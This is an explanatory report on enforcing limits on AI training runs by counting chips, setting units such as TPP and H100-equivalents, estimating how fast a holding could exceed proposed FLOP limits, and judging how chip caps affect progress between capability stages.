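# Counting AI chips and the compute each entity holds to support a limit on training runs

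## What a training-run limit is and why it leads to counting chips

A training-run limit is a rule that nobody may train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Such limits appear mostly in proposals for international agreements, written by researchers who fear that much more capable AI systems would be dangerous and who want a limit that governments can measure. Computation suits this purpose because the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of it. But a training run is a program, and someone outside the building where it runs can't tell it from any other program. People who have tried to work out enforcement have therefore focused on how many of the specialised chips that a large run requires exist, and who has them.

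### Runs, operations and chips

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the network and adjust the weights a little each time, until the network predicts the data well. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as big.

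FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) compares the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed. People in the field use "compute" loosely for either quantity and for the hardware.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for this arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak rate of one Nvidia H100, would take about 32 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand such chips working together at full rate would take less than twelve days. Developers therefore train on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, connected by fast links, which gives a large run a physical footprint.

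A rule must also specify which operations count toward the run. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final round of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. Under the narrow definition, a developer could move work into the stages that don't count.

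### An imperfect proxy for capability

A limit on training compute is meant to limit what models can do. The case for using compute as a stand-in for capability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add compute, along with data and weights.

Practical abilities follow the curve less closely. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple sums until performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as when the question is whether a self-driving car will crash. On either view, nobody can tell from a FLOP total which abilities a model will have.

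The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, for both language models and image classifiers. If that rate held, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce what takes 1.6×10^25 FLOP today. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants a global cap on compute, cites almost exactly the same rate for image recognition in a footnote to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He adds that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long if the rate also applied to the most capable systems. Whoever sets a limit must therefore expect to lower it, and each time it falls, fewer chips are enough to break it.

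A limit on training compute does not cover some dangers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point to narrow models, such as those for military use, that could do serious harm with little compute. Fine-tuning can also make a model considerably more capable using a small fraction of the compute originally used to train it.

Regulators could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object that tests can't cover failures nobody has thought of. A finished model can also be tested only after the training run, whereas a developer can estimate compute before the run starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give tests a secondary role, with regulators lowering the compute threshold when a model matches an earlier one's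 scores with less compute.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should act as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Mistakes matter much more when the same threshold is used to ban training, because a harmless model that exceeds it is never built. Under a reporting rule, the developer of that model would only have to fill in forms.

### The limits that have been proposed

Existing law uses compute thresholds to identify models whose developers take on extra requirements, not to cap training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework that the US published in January 2025. An earlier US threshold, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, also triggered only duties, and President Trump revoked the order.

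Public reporting up to early October 2026 shows no government enforcing a limit on the size of training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no existing regime governed AI compute in the way they proposed.

Proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements or their verification and lists a run limit for four of them.

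| Proposal | Run limit (FLOP) | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | Ban; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Listed as a ban, but see below |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Ban; licensing from 10^25 |
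| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban; licensing from 10^25 |

The second row needs a caution because Al Ramiah and colleagues don't clearly adopt 10^25 FLOP as their own prohibition. They mention it as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, beyond which a run attracts higher scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the group may well have intended the stricter reading, but they don't clearly say so.

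The lowest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a probable cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because they argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that too high a limit could be catastrophic. Some existing models already exceed it. They estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the work done on a model after its main run, which closes part of the gap in definitions described above. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise the permitted runs would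 keep producing stronger models.

Miotti and colleagues aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and Aguirre shares the goal. Their limit is higher than MIRI's, which allows much larger models under licence and makes the accounting easier. For runs of the same length on the same type of chip, breaking MIRI's limit of 10^24 takes a thousandth of the hardware needed to break Aguirre's limit of 10^27, so a count good enough to enforce Aguirre's limit could miss every violator of MIRI's.

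### The act and the means

A government can write rules about training runs above the limit or about the holdings used to perform them. An entity's holding is all the AI chips it owns or can use.

A rule that only bans training runs above the limit does some good, because large companies mostly obey the law, and regulators can demand records and prosecute people who falsify them. It works less well against what Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls a covert adversary, a company or government that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Even an inspector who knows where the data centre is can't tell much from outside, because training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and the two differ in code and data. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer might also split one large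 run into many smaller ones that each stay below the limit.

Discovering a training run after it ends doesn't help much. Shavit points out that people can copy a trained model's weights without detection and use the model on ordinary consumer hardware. A regulator who learns of the run a year later can punish the developer but can't get the model back. The problem is worse between rival states, because each has reason to suspect that the other is training in secret, and a promise about conduct gives them nothing to check.

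Chips can be checked because they are physical, expensive and, for a large run, needed by the thousand. Scher and colleagues therefore supplement their limit on training runs with a rule that nobody may keep a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is the computing rate of one H100 chip; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Other proposals cap the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that a holder may assemble. In each case, the reasoning is that an entity without enough chips can't break the run limit in any reasonable time, whatever it intends.

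Rules that restrict the means of doing something forbidden also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The chips that train models also run them for users, and Pistillo and colleagues note that running a widely used system can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it. A large holding of chips therefore shows that a forbidden run is possible, but is no evidence that one has taken place.

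### From a directory of owners to three tasks

The scheme for checking training runs in Shavit's paper depends on a count of chips. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the owner records the data, settings and intermediate model versions for every training run. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matches a declared and permitted run.

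Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose 1% of an owner's chips were used in a forbidden run, and inspecting any one of them would reveal it. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or roughly 5%. This calculation holds only if the inspector draws from all the owner's chips. If the owner leaves the chips used in the run off the list, no sample from that list will include them.

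Shavit proposed that the countries that produce chips monitor the supply chain and account for every chip, so that no owner could secretly acquire more and then understate the total. This would in effect require a directory of chip owners. Without one, an inspector could confirm that the declared training was lawful but could not tell whether some training had gone undeclared. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been shipped, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for any government to locate, and that these limited how small a run the system could reliably detect.

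Sastry and colleagues put the case for working through hardware more generally. They name four properties that set compute apart from data and algorithms, which anyone can copy:

- **Detectability:** large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- **Excludability:** a supplier or government can keep a physical chip from a user.
- **Quantifiability:** people can measure, report and verify computing power.
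- **Supply chain concentration:** a handful of firms control several steps of production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines that chipmakers use.

Sastry and colleagues derive policies from these properties, including an international registry of AI chips. They call quantification easy, which is true for chips an inspector can examine. Unreported chips are harder to count, and for those the registry has to rely on detectability and the narrow supply chain.

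Koopmanschap and Barten turn this into a scheme of three tasks, building on a grouping in Scher and colleagues. The first is to ensure that all newly made chips enter monitored facilities. The second is to bring existing chips into those facilities, which requires finding the ones that owners fail to declare. The third is to ensure that chips inside the facilities don't perform forbidden runs. The tasks depend on one another. For example, the search for undeclared chips can be finished at the start of the agreement if every new chip enters the system, but it must continue indefinitely if some don't.

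Counting does most of the work in the first two tasks. Production and transfer records show whether the chips that left the factories have arrived where they should, and a gap between chips made and chips declared tells searchers how much might be hidden, though not where. (Physical detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.)

For the third task, a count only provides a list of the chips inspectors must watch. The inventory entry for a thousand chips is the same whether they are answering users' questions or training a forbidden model. Distinguishing the two requires usage verification, which means checking what the chips are doing. Inspectors can use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or mechanisms on the chips themselves, or they can rerun a declared piece of work to see whether the result matches.

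How much an agreement needs to verify chip use depends on how much AI work it permits. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that, as a last resort, authorities can cut the power to a monitored facility and confirm that it stays off. To do that, they need to know little more than where the chips are. Checks on use allow lawful work to continue, which most governments would presumably insist on.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found a registry of chip locations in seven, even though the plans give more attention to misuse of monitored chips than to the other two tasks. They list the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues as the exception, but that plan includes a central database of who owns each chip, where it operates and who it is transferred to.

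## Choosing a unit of count and working out how fast a holding could exceed the limit

The limit on training runs is in FLOP, so the most useful unit for an inventory of chips is one that lets a regulator work out how long each holding would take to perform that many operations. The number of chips is easy to check but a poor guide to speed. Better guides rely on manufacturers' figures and on conventions that differ between organisations.

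### Chips and computing rates

An inspector can verify a chip count by walking through a data centre and reading serial numbers. But chips differ widely in performance. On the measure used in US export rules, Nvidia's B300 rates about 3.4 times as high as its older H100, so a thousand B300s provide far more compute than a thousand H100s. A cap of 10,000 chips would also allow more compute each time holders replaced old chips with new ones.

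Counting FLOP/s solves this problem as long as everyone states the precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so readers could misjudge a rate by a factor of two if its precision isn't stated. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" rates, which assume the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero. These are typically double the "dense" rates, which an inventory should use.

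Total processing performance (TPP) combines rate and precision in one figure. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the office that runs US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplications each followed by an addition. Datasheets count each pair as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, 2 × MacTOPS is 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP barely changes (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

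H100-equivalents are easier to picture, but the unit has at least two definitions. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the ratio of a chip's peak 8-bit rate to the H100's in *AI Chip Owners*, its estimates of who holds the world's AI chips. By that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

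The two definitions agree for most recent chips but can differ for older ones. Epoch uses a chip's 16-bit rate if the chip has no 8-bit mode. Suppose such a chip matched the H100 at 16 bits. Scher and colleagues would count it as one H100-equivalent, while Epoch would count it as about half of one if Epoch still divides by the H100's 8-bit rate. An agreement that used "H100-equivalent" without defining it would invite disputes over older chips.

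Converting a TPP threshold into hardware shows how quickly a number of chips goes out of date. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence when computing power for Chinese and certain other foreign customers exceeds 12 million TPP. The government did not convert that threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives lawyers' estimates. The TPP figures and the 12-million column below come from those estimates, and the other two columns follow from Scher and colleagues' definition.

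| Chip | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 758 | 17 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 574 | 13 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 334 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 223 | 5 |

So the same threshold is about 750 H100s or about 330 B200s. In January 2025 the White House described an earlier allowance, 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. That was right for H100s, but the same allowance comes to about 750 B200s.

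Rounding can determine whether a holding crosses a legal threshold. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at more than 253,184 TPP, which is the total for sixteen H100s at 15,824 each. At the lawyers' figure of 15,832 each, the same sixteen chips come to 253,312 and cross it. An agreement should include a published official rating for every chip model to prevent disputes over this.

A subtler flaw is that TPP doesn't indicate which number format the figure is based on. If a chip's 54,000 TPP came from 4-bit arithmetic, the chip would perform 13,500 trillion operations per second in that format. Its rating would then overstate its value for a run that needs 8-bit numbers.

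### Memory, links and chips outside the definition

All of these rates measure arithmetic, but a chip also has to move data. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compares the H100 with the H200. Both contain the same logic die (the silicon that does the calculating), but the H200 has six stacks of fast memory instead of five, and of a more advanced type. The H200 is therefore better at inference (running a finished model), but it has the same TPP and counts as the same number of H100-equivalents.

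US regulators have started to correct for this. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) relaxed the licensing policy for some chip exports to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Independent laboratories must also confirm how much memory is packaged with the chip and how fast its connections to other chips are.

Scher and colleagues think memory matters less for training than operations per second, and they use the latter as their main measure. But they add two tests to their definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. A group of chips qualifies if it has more memory than sixteen H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even when its computing rate is lower. Sixteen H200s, for example, would qualify on memory alone. Chips in different places count together if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second,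 or if they work on the same task.

Inference chips raise the opposite problem. Epoch's 8-bit comparison accepts either floating-point or integer operations, but training mostly uses floating-point. A chip that is fast only at integer arithmetic could therefore have a high rating and still be poorly suited to breaking a training limit. Counting it in full exaggerates the danger and burdens its owner. The alternative is to let owners argue that their chips can't really train anything. Scher and colleagues avoid that argument by covering any chip that could be configured for either training or inference.

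A registry that copied its definition of an AI chip from the export rules could miss consumer graphics cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 from its main AI chip categories if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. A card just under that level is worth about 0.3 of an H100, so 53 of them in one room would exceed 16 H100-equivalents, although their smaller memory and slower links would make it awkward to train a large model on them. Scher and colleagues see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they add up the computing rate of everything in the cluster instead.

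### Electrical power

Power is the only one of these units that an outsider can estimate without the owner's help. Epoch measures it by each chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most the chip draws in sustained use. A data centre draws about twice the total for its chips because of overheads in the servers and the building.

An H100 has a thermal design power of 700 watts and needs about 1.4 kilowatts of supply. In May 2025 the US government advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. Ten megawatts could supply about 7,000 H100s. The cloud company CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active capacity, according to Epoch AI. That could supply around 600,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out on a small factory's electricity bill.

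Power is a poor legal unit, though. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts would permit more computation each year. Power measurements also include ordinary servers and miss chips in storage. A sensible inventory would record the model and number of chips at each site, since the other figures can be calculated from these. It would state its legal thresholds in TPP or H100-equivalents. Power readings could then provide an independent check on the owner's declaration.

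### The time-to-breach formula

Time to breach is how long a holding would need to complete a run as large as the limit:

t = C / (N × P × u)

C is the limit in FLOP, N is the number of chips and P is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s. Together the chips could perform at most N × P operations per second, but they spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The utilisation, u, is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. The chips would therefore reach the limit in C / (N × P × u) seconds. For a mixture of chip types, N × P is replaced by the sum of N × P for each type.

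Scher and colleagues apply this to sixteen H100s, as do the notes to a nearly identical draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It. They assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. The useful rate is then

16 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10^16 FLOP/s

At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

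This result depends on both the hardware and how the agreement counts operations. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much toward the limit as a 16-bit one. If it counted half as much, the same sixteen chips would need four years to reach 10^24.

### Why MIRI drew its line at sixteen chips

The two times correspond to MIRI's thresholds for approval and for an outright ban. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that someone with sixteen undeclared H100s could reach the approval threshold in about a week. They do so partly because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Reaching the ban threshold would take two years of continuous running, which they say makes a secret attempt "somewhat impractical".

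The calculation alone would support a lower line, since eight chips would take four years to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues set it higher partly because small groups of chips are hard to find. They expect searchers to find a data centre with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own sixteen H100s. They call the current line challenging to enforce, but would let the agreement's technical body lower it, for instance to eight.

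The line does less to enforce MIRI's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The ceiling is meant to prevent large modifications to powerful models that many people already have copies of. Someone with such a copy and sixteen undeclared H100s could reach it in 73 days. Scher and colleagues' case for the line relies on the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds and doesn't address this one.

Several groups of sixteen could also work together, and ten of them would reach 10^24 in the same 73 days if working together didn't slow them down. The agreement forbids this, and the tests on memory and links are partly meant to make it harder. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second as the threshold for links because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users won't cross it by accident.

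Better algorithms would make the limit less effective even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, a little faster than the rates mentioned earlier. To keep the same protection, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would also have to shrink threefold each year. A threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second, which is less than a single B200. A fixed threshold would probably not stay effective without the restrictions on algorithm research that they propose.

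### Larger holdings

The MIRI assumptions give almost exactly 10^15 useful FLOP/s per H100. The table uses 10^15 for every H100-equivalent and shows how long holdings of different sizes would take to exceed three of the proposed limits.

| Holding (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
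| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1.74 million, all in one run | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours | 6.7 days |

The last row represents a very large AI company's entire chip supply. If those chips were all H100s, they would need about 2.4 gigawatts of power, nearly three times CoreWeave's active capacity.

The very short times in the table mean only that a lack of computing power would not hold the developer back. Nobody would really train a model in ten minutes, because the steps of a training run have to happen in order and only so many chips can usefully share each step. New hardware also takes weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, according to Epoch.

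Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, practically every notable data centre could exceed the limit within days. The size of a declared holding therefore hardly helps a regulator decide whom to worry about, and enforcement depends almost entirely on checking what the chips do and finding undeclared ones. Size is more useful under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a holder with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need three years to reach it, while one with 100,000 could do so in four months.

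The formula also assumes that the holding stays the same size, which matters little over a few weeks but a lot over years. A holder that started with 10,000 H100-equivalents and steadily doubled its stock every year would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 1.7 years instead of 3.2.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

Each assumption multiplies the result, so errors compound. The table below starts from the same base of 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The 30% utilisation and the loss of half the useful rate between sites are illustrative values, not measurements.

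| Assumption | 10,000 to reach 10^24 | 100,000 to reach 10^27 | 1.74 million to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 28 hours | 116 days | 6.7 days |
| 16-bit precision | 56 hours | 231 days | 13 days |
| 30% utilisation | 46 hours | 193 days | 11 days |
| Both | 3.9 days | 386 days | 22 days |
| Both, and half the rate lost between sites | 7.7 days | 2.1 years | 44 days |

The assumptions matter most in the middle column. A holder of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in four months or in two years, depending on the assumptions, and a regulator might reasonably treat those cases differently. In the other two columns, the holder could exceed the limit within weeks even under the least favourable assumptions.

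Links between sites are the hardest of these factors to estimate. Chips in one run must keep exchanging results, and connections between distant buildings are slower than those inside one. How much this slows a run depends on the training method, which a developer can adapt to slow links. It would be unwise to assume that sites can't share a run and count each one separately. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US rule with the 12-million threshold adds together data centres that share resources and workloads. Even if it lost nine-tenths of its base rate, the largest holding in the table would still reach 10^27 in about ten weeks.

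A regulator who is unsure which values to use should choose those that favour the violator, because overestimating the time creates false confidence. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so for a given chip and precision the time is always at least half the base figure. For sixteen H100s and a limit of 10^24, the minimum is one year.

Precision has no such floor, because designers can keep shortening the numbers. Four B300s, at 216,000 TPP, fall within MIRI's threshold for chip holdings. If that rating came from 4-bit arithmetic and a developer could train that way at 50% utilisation, the four chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 14 months, compared with two years for sixteen H100s. They would be faster because TPP gives less weight to shorter operations and MIRI's training limit does not. Weighting operations the same way in both measures would close the gap, but the agreement would then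 need a figure for how much a 4-bit operation really contributes to training.

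## How the size of a holding affects the speed of moving between capability stages

A developer that keeps every training run under the limit can still use the rest of its chips to improve its models, and a developer with more chips can probably do this faster. How much faster is disputed. If the effect is large, a limit on single runs must be combined with a cap on chip holdings, but if it is small, the cap burdens chip owners for little benefit.

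Forecasters often describe AI progress as a series of capability stages, or defined levels of ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a stage called Automated Coder, at which AI fully automates coding, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up the AI. The same group's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes after that. Group members' median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. To illustrate their proposals, they suppose that moving from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed would take 1.5 years. They worry that, with so little time between stages, safeguards for one stage might not be ready before the next arrives.

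### Four ways that chips speed up progress

The most obvious use of extra chips is a larger final run, the one that produces the model a company releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, ten times the training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Once a developer's runs reach a training-run limit, it can gain nothing more this way.

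Before a final training run, developers also use chips to test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. With more chips, they can try more ideas at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of this went to final runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the stock market.

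The OpenAI figure is rough. The total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over time. But the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure. GPT-4.5 was the most uncertain large item, with estimates of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the high end of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. A more important caveat is that these are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP was probably lower.

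An entity can also use its chips for reinforcement learning, which mostly happens after pre-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Chips can generate separate attempts at the same time with little communication, so this work is easier to spread out than pre-training. It is also less efficient. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak rate, and they use lower ranges for reinforcement learning because producing the attempts is a form of inference.

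A developer can move to a more capable model without a larger final training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, nearly double the 2024 figure.

Finally, chips can run AI systems that do the research themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs. One leading developer's chips could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. AI already does some of this work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level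 human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### What a limit on single runs leaves open

If OpenAI had faced only a limit on training runs in 2024, about nine-tenths of its R&D spending on compute could have continued as before. OpenAI could also have moved the money for its final training runs into experiments.

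A big holder can do a very large amount of permitted work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for R&D. At 16-bit precision and a modest 15% utilisation, that half would perform about 4×10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 4,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, 400 of 10^25 or four of 10^27. The same developer can therefore make more full-size runs under a lower limit.

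Each run below the limit can teach the developer something about how to train the next model. A limit on single runs therefore restricts the size of models but leaves most of the search for better methods unrestricted. A cap on holdings would slow that search too, because it restricts the compute available for experiments, reinforcement learning and AI researchers.

### A simple model of serial and parallel work

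How much a cap slows a developer depends on how much of the work more chips can speed up. A simple model separates the two kinds of work:

T = S + W / (N × P × u)

T is the time needed to move from one capability stage to the next. S is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, however many chips the developer has. W is the compute the stage requires, in FLOP. The last part is the time-to-breach formula with W in place of the limit.

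The largest part of S is probably training runs. Chan and colleagues say that these can take three months or more, and a developer often needs the result of one before it can plan the next. In the table, a stage requires 10^27 FLOP (W), and each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations per second. S is either 90 days, about one long training run, or 730 days, about eight in a row. All of these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured S or W for a real stage.

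| Serial time (S) | Holding of 10,000 | Holding of 100,000 | How much faster the larger holder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1,247 days | 206 days | 6.1 times |
| 730 days | 1,887 days | 846 days | 2.2 times |

Having ten times the chips makes the larger developer about six times as fast when there is little serial work, but only about twice as fast when there is a lot. The gap between the two developers is 1,041 days in both rows because S delays them equally. A large S therefore sets a minimum time for every developer, here two years, but doesn't keep the smaller one from falling years behind.

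Suppose a government capped holdings at 20,000 H100-equivalents. The larger developer would then need 669 days instead of 206 if S were 90 days, and 1,309 days instead of 846 if S were 730 days. The cap adds 463 days in both cases, but it matters more in the first, where the developer would otherwise have finished in 206 days.

An observer can't easily tell how much of a stage is serial work, which extra chips don't speed up. If a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents takes three years to complete a stage, the serial work might account for three months of that time or for thirty. With ten times the chips, the developer would have needed about six months in the first case and more than thirty in the second.

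The model also treats everything outside S as perfectly parallel, which research rarely is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) raises research effort to a power λ of at most 1 to allow for duplicated work. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would produce only about 3.2 times the rate of progress. S might also shrink. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

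### Compute overhang

Capabilities could also rise quickly if a run limit ends or someone breaks it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" for the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by using more training compute. Overhang can be measured in orders of magnitude.

If a limit of 10^25 FLOP ended, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could reach about 8.6×10^27 FLOP in its first hundred-day run at the rate used above, some 860 times the old limit. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach only about nine times the old limit.

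Capabilities may or may not jump as far as compute, and AI Impacts compares two simple possibilities. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers catch up with it once they are free to. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves developers two years behind where they would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where.

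How easily a developer can catch up depends partly on how much a very large training run benefits from earlier ones. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of the same size in 2018. If that model would have been only slightly weaker, capability depends mostly on compute and catching up is easy. But developers learn from each increase in scale, and a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and a developer that pauses misses some of these. AI Impacts concludes that full catch-up is less realistic than a view based on compute alone suggests.

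If catch-up is the better description, a cap on holdings reduces the jump by limiting how many chips the developer has. It does so reliably only if the cap outlasts the run limit or governments also restrict the total number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about eleven times as large after two years. A developer could buy or rent some of the new chips as soon as the cap ended. It could also get existing ones, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of spare capacity "dry tinder" and thinks an international agreement could produce a lot of it.

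If progress resumes at its old rate, there is no jump for the cap to prevent. The cap would still slow research while the limit was in force, and developers would have learned less by the time it ended.

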